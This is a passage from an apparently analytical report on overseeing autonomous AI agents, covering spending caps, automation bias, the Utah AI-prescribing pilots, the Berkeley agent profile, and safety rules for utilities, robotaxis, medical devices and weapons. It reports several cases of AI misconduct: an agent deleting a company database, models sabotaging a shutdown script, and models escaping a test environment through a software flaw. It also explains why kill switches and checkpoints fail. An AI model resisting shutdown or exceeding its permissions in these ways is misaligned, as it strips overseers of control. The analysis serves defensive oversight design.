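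Some wrong actions will get through, and limits on rate and spending cap the loss from them. If the hospital's agent can make 100 payments an hour of up to £2,000 each, it can lose £200,000 an hour. If staff take three hours to notice a fraud, the loss could reach £600,000. A cap of £10,000 a day on unapproved payments reduces the possible loss to £10,000, though on a busy day some honest suppliers will wait longer to be paid. The hospital also needs a cap for each supplier, because a fraudster could split a false invoice for £9,000 into five payments of £1,800 and never trigger an approval.

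A rate limit would not have protected PocketOS, which lost its database to a single command. For actions like that, the operator has to remove the permission, delay the action or have a person approve it.

### The six-agency guidance

In their guidance, the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain sort the risks of AI agents into five kinds.

| Kind of risk | What can go wrong | Example |
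|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | A calendar assistant can read everybody's meetings |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure or out of date | A compromised scheduling component exposes the customer accounts |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, deceives people or obeys an attacker | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
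| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | One agent invents an answer and the others accept it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell what caused an outcome | Several agents handle a payment, and their separate logs hide which one went wrong |

The agencies' scenarios show that these kinds of risk overlap, and PocketOS had at least the first three. The list is still useful because different people are responsible for the remedies. Whoever issues credentials can address privilege risks, but only someone who sees the whole system can address structural risks. The agencies recommend STPA for structural risks.

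The agencies' most important advice on approval is that designers or operators should decide when an agent must ask for it, and never leave that decision to the agent. An agent that misjudges an action will often misjudge whether the action needs approval. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data apparently treated the deletion as a routine fix. The agencies want a person to approve any action where an error could do serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until someone has reviewed it, since the logs may be the only evidence of what the agent did.

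They also recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent, so that the operator can restore one that behaved well, and making it possible to undo the agent's actions after a task.

The agencies then write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", a limit that few companies seem likely to observe. Yet they open the guidance by remarking that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors and support mission-critical capabilities". Some of this use is compatible with the limit, because an agent can do low-risk work in a high-risk setting. For example, it can summarise maintenance reports at a power station without operating the station. But it is hard to describe a mission-critical capability as low-risk.

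In other passages, the limit looks more like a starting point. The agencies advise operators to begin with low-risk tasks, expand access in phases, and require both agreement between several agents and human approval for high-stakes actions. An agent confined to low-risk tasks would never take such an action. In July, after the Hugging Face breach, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) restated the advice in this milder form, with autonomy "increasing only as confidence and assurance measures mature".

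The strict version better fits the evidence that Bilal and colleagues found, at least for agents built on language models, which are the guidance's main subject. But it offers little help to an operator who has already exceeded the limit. A utility whose agent already changes settings on live equipment needs to know whether to withdraw it and by what date, or which safeguards would justify keeping it. The agencies list many safeguards but give no rule for deciding when they are sufficient.

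### What automation adds to the expected loss

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, offer a formula that could help with such decisions. They split the expected loss from one decision into three factors:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the chance that the system fails, for example by producing a wrong order. P(H | F, A) is the chance that the failure leads to harm at automation level A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average size of the harm if there is any. The formula follows from ordinary probability if harm comes only from failures and the chance of a failure does not depend on A.

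Developers who concentrate on accuracy neglect the middle factor. If every wrong output does harm once the system acts on it, this factor equals the share of wrong outputs that the system acts on. A company could estimate that share by planting wrong outputs in a copy of the system and counting how many the copy acts on.

Srivastava and Sah set A to the highest of three scores: how much the system decides alone, how hard it is to override, and how slowly people detect a failure. A system whose every decision needs approval would score 0.5 for authority, but its A might still be 0.9 if nobody would notice a failure for days. In that case, adding an approver would not lower A until detection improved.

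One example is Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm. On 1 August 2012 it installed new trading software with a configuration error that reactivated disused code. The software traded for 45 minutes before staff stopped it, and the firm lost about $440 million. The loss nearly exhausted its capital, and another company later acquired the firm.

Srivastava and Sah put A at 0.9, use the same number for the chance that a failure spreads, and estimate the maximum exposure at $500 million. They then solve for the remaining factor:

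440 = P(F) × 0.9 × 500, so P(F) ≈ 0.98

This calculation uses an actual loss where the formula requires an average, so it implies that 98% of such software releases would fail. It cannot show how often Knight's releases failed, because it includes only the one that did.

They also use the 0.98 in both of their alternative histories. In one, better oversight cuts the chance of spread to 0.15 and the expected loss to about $74 million. In the other, better testing cuts the chance of failure to 0.1 and the expected loss to $45 million. The 0.15 and 0.1 are also assumptions.

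The formula works better with a failure rate from before the event. Suppose one release in 1,000 contains an error this serious. With a 0.9 chance of spread and a loss of $440 million, the expected loss is $396,000 per release. Approval and alarms that cut the chance of spread to 0.15 would reduce the expected loss to $66,000, so they would be worth up to $330,000 per release. A firm that one such loss could destroy should be willing to pay more, because the expected loss understates how much ruin would harm it.

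Oversight can also reduce the size of the harm, which is fixed in the formula. Knight lost nearly $10 million a minute on average. If the losses were steady, an automatic stop after five minutes would have limited them to about $49 million. The failure would still have spread, so the stop reduces the third factor, although Srivastava and Sah count their five-minute stop as reducing the second. The distinction matters for fast systems because a stop only limits a loss that has already begun, instead of preventing it as approval does.

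Srivastava and Sah conclude that operators of highly automated systems should move money from testing to oversight, but the formula alone does not support this, because high automation makes testing more valuable too. Testing that halves the failure rate saves $198,000 per release at a 0.9 chance of spread, but only $33,000 at 0.15. Their conclusion holds if the first few oversight measures are cheap for what they achieve. That is plausible for a spending cap or an automatic stop, which cost little to run. Human approval costs much more, and its effect depends on how well people do it.

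### Whether a human approver reduces the risk

People tend to accept an automated system's recommendations even when they have evidence against them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students perform a simulated flight task, some with a reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and some without. When the computer did not report an event, the students using it noticed the event about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those working without it. When the computer made a wrong recommendation, the students using it followed the recommendation in roughly two thirds of cases, even though the instruments in front of them were correct.

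Professionals do better, though not reliably. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced chose the right category 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. An approver as skilled as the very experienced group would still have let through more than half of the wrong suggestions.

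Human approval becomes less reliable as the number of requests grows. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts from hospital prescribing software. Many of these overrides were probably right because the alerts were irrelevant to the patient, but repeatedly dismissing irrelevant alerts leaves doctors poorly prepared to notice an important one. In a 2017 study by Ancker and colleagues, primary-care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit.

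Agents can easily generate this many requests. The reversibility guard that Waghmare and Sufi tested would have triggered about 1.6 approval requests per task. At that rate, a team whose agents complete 500 tasks a day would face 800 requests. Even at 30 seconds each, which is little time to examine a change to a live system, reviewing them would occupy one person for nearly seven hours.

If something goes wrong in the middle of an operation, the person also needs time to understand it. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long 26 drivers took to resume control in a simulator at 70 miles per hour. With no emergency, they took between 2 and 26 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who were watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who were reading. At that speed, a car travels about 800 metres in 26 seconds. An approver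 in an office has longer, but every approval point still needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers. The agent can wait if it is making a payment, but waiting might be the more dangerous choice in the hospital network's search for a bed.

A human approver can add more errors than they remove. Suppose an AI's recommendations are wrong in 1 case in 100. A reviewer catches half of these errors but also changes 1 in 100 of the correct recommendations to something wrong. The result is about 1.5 errors per 100 cases (0.5 + 0.99), up from 1 without review. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They still did better than people alone, so the result is not an argument for removing the AI.

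None of these experiments tested an approver who could simply refuse an agent's irreversible actions. The balance is more favourable in that case, because a wrong refusal usually causes a delay, while a wrong approval can destroy the database. Even a reviewer who catches only 46% of dangerous actions nearly halves the number carried out. But it is a mistake to treat that reviewer as almost infallible, or to remove another protection because a person is now checking.

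An operator can measure how often reviewers catch faulty requests by planting some among the real ones. Reviewers catch more when they are asked for approval less often, which usually means removing some of the agent's permissions. The operator can also have reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's, though this loses most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### Staged oversight in Utah

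Staged autonomy, like staged exposure, proceeds in steps, with supervision loosening as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatment to adults, who answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians must independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews each one afterwards. After that, physicians review a sample of prescriptions and every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a doctor.

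ABC News reports monthly reviews of a 10% sample in the last stage, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly reviews of a sample. To advance to the next stage, the AI must agree with physicians 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, called the first hundred patients "really critically important" in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. A hundred patients would almost certainly reveal a common problem, such as the AI misreading one face in ten. But a hundred cases without a particular harm support only the claim that it affects fewer than about 3 patients in 100. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 10% chance of appearing among the first 100 patients and a 39% chance of appearing by the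 500th. Somebody also has to recognise the harm when it appears, and some harms take longer to appear than the first stage's four-week minimum.

The first stage is even less informative than these figures suggest, because the doctors would presumably stop a dangerous prescription before the patient received it. A lack of adverse events would then show only that the AI is safe when two doctors check its work. Evidence about the AI alone comes from how often the doctors disagree with it, and 100 cases are too few to measure that precisely. Assuming one prescription per patient, an AI with a true agreement rate of 93% would have a 29% chance of reaching the 95% target by luck. An AI with a true rate of 96%, about what the company reports from earlier cases, would miss the target about one time in five.

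Doctors' agreement with the AI also doesn't show that its recommendations are safe. If the doctors see a recommendation before they form a view, automation bias will raise the agreement rate. Fadul both advises the company and belongs to the physician team that oversees the pilot, according to ASCO AI in Oncology, so at least one overseer has an interest in the result.

An earlier Utah pilot shows that physicians' agreement with an AI is hard to interpret. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that Doctronic has used an AI to renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs since January 2026, with physicians reviewing its output for the first 250 patients. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians agreed with the AI's renewal decisions in 91% of cases, and in 97% after a second physician's review. Either the first doctors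 were often wrong or the second deferred to the AI, and the percentages don't show which. Both explanations suggest that one doctor's approval is an unreliable standard.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked for that pilot to be suspended. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the request in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still approving every renewal. That answer is reasonable for the first stage, but it does not address the last stage, in which the AI would renew prescriptions by itself and doctors would check a random sample.

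Sampling often misses rare errors. Suppose Nolla's AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, one of them harmful, and physicians review 10%. The sample has about a 10% chance each month of including the harmful one. Reviewing every reported side effect helps a great deal with harms the patient will notice, such as a painful rash, but much less if the AI mistakes something serious for acne and the patient notices no new symptoms.

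A third Utah pilot, in which the company Legion renews psychiatric medication, has stricter conditions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. More checks and higher targets make sense for drugs that can do more harm. Still, ruling out a harm that affects one patient in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases, so neither pilot can do so by counting cases.

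The acne pilot is still probably a reasonable experiment, mainly because it limits what the AI may do. The AI chooses from a list of approved topical treatments and may not prescribe pills or treat severe acne. These limits stay the same however many patients it treats. If Nolla adds other drugs, as it hopes to, the record with acne creams will provide little evidence about them, and Nolla should start again with a hundred fully supervised cases.

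### The Berkeley profile and its critics

Utah's AI has no obvious way to avoid its reviewers, but a general-purpose agent might have one. In February 2026, the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published its *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, which adapts the US government's voluntary AI risk framework to agents. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the profile, by Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four others, treats model-centred approaches as inadequate for systems that make independent decisions.

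The profile defines levels of autonomy from L0 to L5 and recommends least privilege, with permissions based on the agent's role. It proposes checkpoints at which a person reviews the agent's work. These occur when the agent reaches a set limit, such as a length of time without supervision or a number of requests to other services, or after an event such as a request outside its agreed scope. The profile also calls for automatic shutdown when an agent crosses a threshold, manual shutdown as a last resort, and safeguards that prevent the agent from circumventing either.

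Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for agents and approves of its decision to treat them as untrusted, but argues that these controls work only on an agent that complies. A checkpoint after 50 requests comes too late if the tenth did the damage. A shutdown may fail if the agent treats it as an obstacle, and the profile itself cites tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100. Stopping one agent does not stop other agents that it has already given work and credentials. Permissions fixed at the start may not suit an agent whose scope changes as it works.

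The critique's alternative is a set of controls that apply before the agent acts. A person authorises sensitive actions, a filter blocks anything outside an approved list, and a dry run compares the agent's planned actions with its permissions. Limits on rate and scope contain the damage, and after a stop the operator isolates the agent and reverses its changes.

The criticism of late checkpoints is convincing, since a review every 50 requests would have been useless at PocketOS. But the claim that agents do not act in discrete steps where somebody could insert a check goes too far. A language model can delete a file or pay an invoice only by sending a tool call to the software around it, and that software can block each call. The Berkeley checkpoints could work this way if the software applied them before each call and used the type of action as the trigger.

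Some of the profile's controls work even if the agent doesn't comply. Least privilege does, as long as something outside the agent enforces it, as the bank does for the hospital. Fixed permissions are then an advantage, because the agent may want a wider scope but has to ask for it. Giving every helper a short-lived credential that depends on the first agent's partly solves the problem of delegated work. When the operator cancels the first agent's credential, the helpers lose their access too, though this doesn't undo anything they have already sent.

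The figure of 79 out of 100 appears to come from a 2025 test by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's model o3 interfered with a shutdown script. When the instructions told the model to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 7 out of 100. The instruction helped, but 7 out of 100 is still far too many for a last resort. A stop button should run on a system that the agent cannot write to, and it should cut off the agent's credentials and computing power.

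The Stanford proposals therefore depend as much as the Berkeley ones on controls that the agent cannot alter. A filter gives no protection if the agent can edit the approved list. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public record does not show who writes such lists at AI companies.

The Hugging Face breach raises a harder objection to relying on permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that OpenAI's models got out of their test environment partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI was hosting. The models had no permission to reach the internet but were capable enough to reach it anyway. A well-enforced permission is a firm limit for most agents in warehouses and finance departments, but if a model can find new flaws in the software enforcing that permission, the operator needs a second barrier that does not run on that software, such as a bank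 that applies its own limit or a valve that closes without any computer.

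## Rules for AI in power and water plants, road vehicles, medicine and weapons

Rules requiring operators to fit a barrier, such as a valve that closes without a computer, vary by industry. In the United States, a company needs a regulator's permission to sell an AI that diagnoses eye disease, but the most detailed official advice on AI in power and water plants is voluntary. Robotaxi companies and the armed forces largely judge for themselves whether their systems are ready, under quite different kinds of supervision.

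### Power and water plants

Power and water companies depend on operational technology, the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes. In December 2025 the US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published guidance on using AI in this equipment. Seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand contributed. The guidance sorts uses of AI by the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing a plant's systems into layers.

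| Level | What is there | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves and pumps | They supply the data that trains the models |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that regulate one process | Small models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | The screens and software from which operators run one process | Early warnings of equipment trouble |
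| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that store and analyse data from the whole site | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office computers | Language models and agents that work on business processes and exported plant data |

The agencies expect predictive models at the lower levels and language models mainly on the business network. They prefer designs in which the plant sends its data out and no outside system has a standing connection into the plant. An AI that can read the chlorine level but has no access to the dosing pump cannot change the dose itself, but its errors could still lead an operator to set the wrong dose.

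The agencies' firmest judgement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants, because they may produce plausible but false information. The agencies mean physical safety, so the advice clearly excludes a language model that decides when to shut down a boiler. It is less clear whether the advice also excludes one on the business network (level 4) that ranks next month's repairs. If the model puts a worn relief valve at the bottom of the list and a busy manager accepts the list, it has in effect made a safety decision. A company could prevent this by letting only engineers change the maintenance dates of safety equipment.

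The advice for other kinds of AI is milder. Operators should limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. This advice would apply to the controllers at Fadhili.

The agencies also tell operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the AI's output falls below a required level of performance or safety. They give no figures, which is reasonable because a figure that suited a reservoir would be useless in a power station, but their worked example does not show how to choose one either. In the example, an AI should predict generator failures 30 days ahead, cut downtime by 25% and cut maintenance costs by 15%. The example also limits how much network capacity the data may use, but it requires only that false alarms be rare and useful. The one risk it lists is replacing equipment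 too early, although missing a failing generator would usually be worse.

A threshold has to leave enough time to act. Suppose an AI sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks, and treated water spends four hours in a tank before it reaches anyone. An independent sensor takes a reading every ten minutes. After two bad readings in a row, the plant returns to a fixed dosing formula, and staff need an hour to switch customers to another tank. When they finish, the badly treated water is still more than two and a half hours from the first tap. Water and electricity both have to be supplied continuously, but a power grid has no such margin because supply and demand have to match almost from second to second. Its return to conventional control therefore has to be automatic.

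The agencies also advise operators to compare the rate of false alarms with the rate of real faults. Suppose a utility has 1,000 pumps, two of which develop a fault each month, and uses an AI that detects 90% of faults but also raises an alarm for 1% of healthy pumps each month. The AI will produce about ten false alarms a month and fewer than two real ones. If five out of six alarms are false, staff may soon stop checking them carefully.

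Staff also have to be able to run the plant without the AI. The agencies warn that manual skills erode, and suggest training people to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the vibration of a machine. Manual skills helped Ukraine recover from a cyberattack in December 2015 that did not involve AI. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers, and the companies restored it within hours, largely because crews could go to the substations and close the breakers by hand.

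In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber attacks ever since. They also expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. The comparison supports acting early, since a manual bypass is much cheaper to install along with a new system than after the staff who could use it have left, but it does not show how often AI will fail in a power station.

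Pendleton and colleagues add that AI in turn depends on electricity, water and telecommunications. A grid company whose AI runs in a distant data centre could therefore lose access to it during a blackout, when it is supposed to help. The procedure for restarting the grid should work without the AI.

The European Union has binding rules, though most are not yet in force. Its AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The developer must then manage risks throughout the system's life, keep logs, design for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and robustness. The operator must assign competent people to supervise it. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the duties apply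 from 2 August 2028.

Two of the Act's terms will be difficult to apply. The first is "safety component", which means a component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. This seems to include an AI that sets chlorine doses. But the Act's preamble describes safety components in infrastructure as protective parts that the infrastructure can function without, such as water-pressure monitors, and a waterworks needs its dosing system. The second term is "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, which must be reported within two days. A company that restores power after 30 hours could argue that the disruption was reversible, though a separate rule would require it to report any death during the outage.

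There is little public evidence of how AI performs in power and water plants, since Yokogawa's results concern gas and chemical plants. Utilities do not have to file public reports of AI failures comparable to the crash reports that robotaxi companies file.

### Road vehicles

A driverless car makes every driving decision itself, but only within its operational design domain, the set of conditions for which its developer designed it. These conditions usually include a mapped area, types of road, speeds and weather. The car can easily stay inside the mapped area because it tracks its location, but it is harder for it to detect when the other conditions are no longer met. The San Francisco power cut changed the conditions around hundreds of robotaxis while they were still inside their mapped area. The hardest constraint is time, because the car may have a second or less to make a decision.

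Engineers rely on several safety standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed brake sensor. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, when the system misinterprets its surroundings, as Cruise's car did when it misclassified its collision. UL 4600 describes what a safety case for a driverless vehicle should contain. US federal law does not require companies to follow any of these standards. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal rules on equipment such as brakes and lights, and the regulator, NHTSA, can force a recall if it finds a defect. States decide whether driverless cars may carry passengers, and California issues permits for this.

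NHTSA also requires companies to report crashes, which makes driverless cars the best documented autonomous systems in the four domains. Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers, announced on 24 September 2026, covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June (Waymo, 2026). The human figures come from police records in the same areas, and Waymo weights them towards the districts where its cars drive most.

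In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. They took every crash report that companies with highly automated vehicles had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024, which left 977 incidents after they removed duplicates. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported, so the researchers judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates.

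| Source and type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Waymo: any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo: any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| IIHS: reportable to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–76%) |

The intervals in the table are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes in each row and treat the human rate as exact. They account for chance but not for errors in the comparison. The top row is based on only three Waymo crashes, where average drivers would have had about 58. Waymo leaves a crash out of that row until it obtains the police report. If three such crashes were missing, the reduction would still be about 90%.

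Part of the human injury rate is an estimate, because Waymo raises the police figures to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be about 74%. Robotaxis' empty trips, with nobody on board to injure, probably explain little of the difference, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injuries.

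The two studies differ most over San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while the IIHS article *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a 35% reduction in reportable crashes. In Austin, where the sample was small, the IIHS found a crash rate 4% above that of human drivers. The studies cover different periods and count different types of crashes. The human benchmark probably matters too. The IIHS used averages for whole urban areas, including suburbs, while Waymo drove mostly in dense districts, where people also crash more. The IIHS figure may therefore understate Waymo's safety advantage in San Francisco.

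Waymo's advantage also depends on the type of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) examined 56.7 million miles and found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). The reduction in rear-end collisions is much smaller. Waymo's latest data show 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, against 169 expected from human drivers, and these make up nearly half of its remaining injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often. The remaining problem is therefore mostly other drivers hitting robotaxis from behind, and unexpected stops may contribute to it.

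None of these figures shows whether driverless cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show that they are at least as safe as people. Waymo has driven almost that far, but in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. The Waymo was not to blame, but the crash still counts because the statistics for human drivers also include blameless ones. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes. Its comparison also covers only surface streets, so it gives no evidence about motorways.

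People disagree about which human drivers driverless vehicles should be compared with. The average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter goal, that driverless vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Nobody can calculate the crash rate of such drivers directly, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The nearest evidence is a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models. Those people are not all careful drivers, but they made fewer claims than drivers in general.

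Both comparisons take their mileage from Waymo, which publishes it voluntarily. Other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which lets it cover every company that files reports. However, it could not distinguish between two companies with the same mix, even if one company's cars crashed ten times as often. A law requiring companies to publish mileage would fix this at little expense. IIHS president David Harkey said that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion, and Teoh and colleagues call their own method unsustainable because people have to read every report.

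The results also average over many versions of Waymo's software. A new version could be worse in some rare situation long before the average changed. Waymo therefore uses its own safety case and tests, rather than the crash record, to decide whether to release an update.

### Medical devices that change after approval

Medical regulators have the same problem with updates and a formal procedure for handling it. Traditionally, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expected a manufacturer to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That works better for a hip implant than for a program whose maker wants to retrain it every few months. In 2022 Congress authorized the FDA to approve some future changes together with the device, under a predetermined change control plan.

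The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides such a plan into three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how users will receive the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together

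The manufacturer can release a change without applying again only if the change follows the plan and passes its tests. The device must also keep its intended use. A program that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays could be updated to read images from a new make of scanner, but not to diagnose cancer.

A pass mark is useful only if the test can reliably show whether the program meets it. If the program detects 90% of collapsed lungs and the plan requires the maker to measure this figure to within 2 percentage points, the maker needs about 860 X-rays of patients who have the condition. If one X-ray in 50 shows it, the maker has to collect about 43,000 ordinary X-rays or find the positive cases some other way. The plan should also compare every version with the original, because small losses permitted at each update can add up. The same can happen when AI developers compare each model with the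 previous one.

The plans suit devices whose makers control the model. They would be hard to write for a device built on another company's language model, because the device maker may not know what the next version will change. The European AI Act takes a similar approach to the FDA's, allowing changes that the developer specified in advance and included in the first assessment, and requiring a new assessment for other substantial changes.

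For original approval, the FDA accepts different kinds of evidence for different devices. Many AI devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device, often as shown by tests on stored images rather than a new clinical trial. The FDA usually wants more evidence for a new kind of device. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) reports usable results for 819 patients in ordinary clinics. The system detected 87% of those with more than mild disease (95% confidence interval 82% to 91%) and correctly cleared 91% of the others.

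On those figures, IDx-DR misses about one diseased patient in eight. That was acceptable partly because the system can only refer the patient to a specialist or recommend another test in a year, and the disease usually progresses slowly enough for the next test to catch a missed case in time. The same error rate would be much harder to accept in a program that ruled out heart attacks and sent people home.

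The hardest constraint in medicine also varies with the device. An automated insulin pump has to adjust its dose every few minutes, day and night, and needs a preset dose to fall back on. The difficulty with a screening program is late feedback, because a doctor may not learn for a year that a negative result was wrong. By then the program may have made the same mistake with thousands of other patients. By contrast, when a robotaxi's error causes a crash, the company usually learns of it within seconds.

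A program can also work well in its maker's tests and badly elsewhere. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested software from the health records company Epic that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it, although it had not been through FDA review. Across 38,455 hospital stays, it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis and still raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

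FDA review does not prevent every problem. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A recall can be a minor software correction, so these figures do not show how many patients were harmed. They suggest that faults often appear soon after a device is first used on ordinary patients, which is a reason to monitor the first year closely. The Utah prescribing pilots, which operate under agreements with the state, begin with close monitoring.

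### Weapons

Unlike systems in the other domains, weapons are meant to cause harm, so the safety question is whether they harm the wrong people. An enemy also tries to deceive them, jam their communications and exploit their weaknesses. Time is often the hardest constraint. A ship may have less than a minute to stop an incoming missile, and a wrong decision to fire cannot be undone.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive permits both. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate". A commander who sends an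 autonomous weapon into an area known to contain only enemy tanks could meet this standard without approving each shot.

Senior officials have to review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before forces use them. To get approval, developers must show that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must also show that it keeps to the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, stops or asks the operator for instructions. Operators must be able to understand the weapon and switch it off, and lawyers must review it. If its behaviour changes, for example because of machine learning, it must be tested again. The directive has no equivalent of the FDA's advance approval for planned changes.

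The directive also allows exceptions. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against fast attacks under an operator's supervision do not need the senior review. This exemption is practical because such weapons have existed for decades and a person who had to approve every shot would often be too late. But supervision has failed in these systems. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide.

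The directive is an internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. The European AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, but the laws of war still apply. Among other things, they require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

#### The strike on the school in Minab

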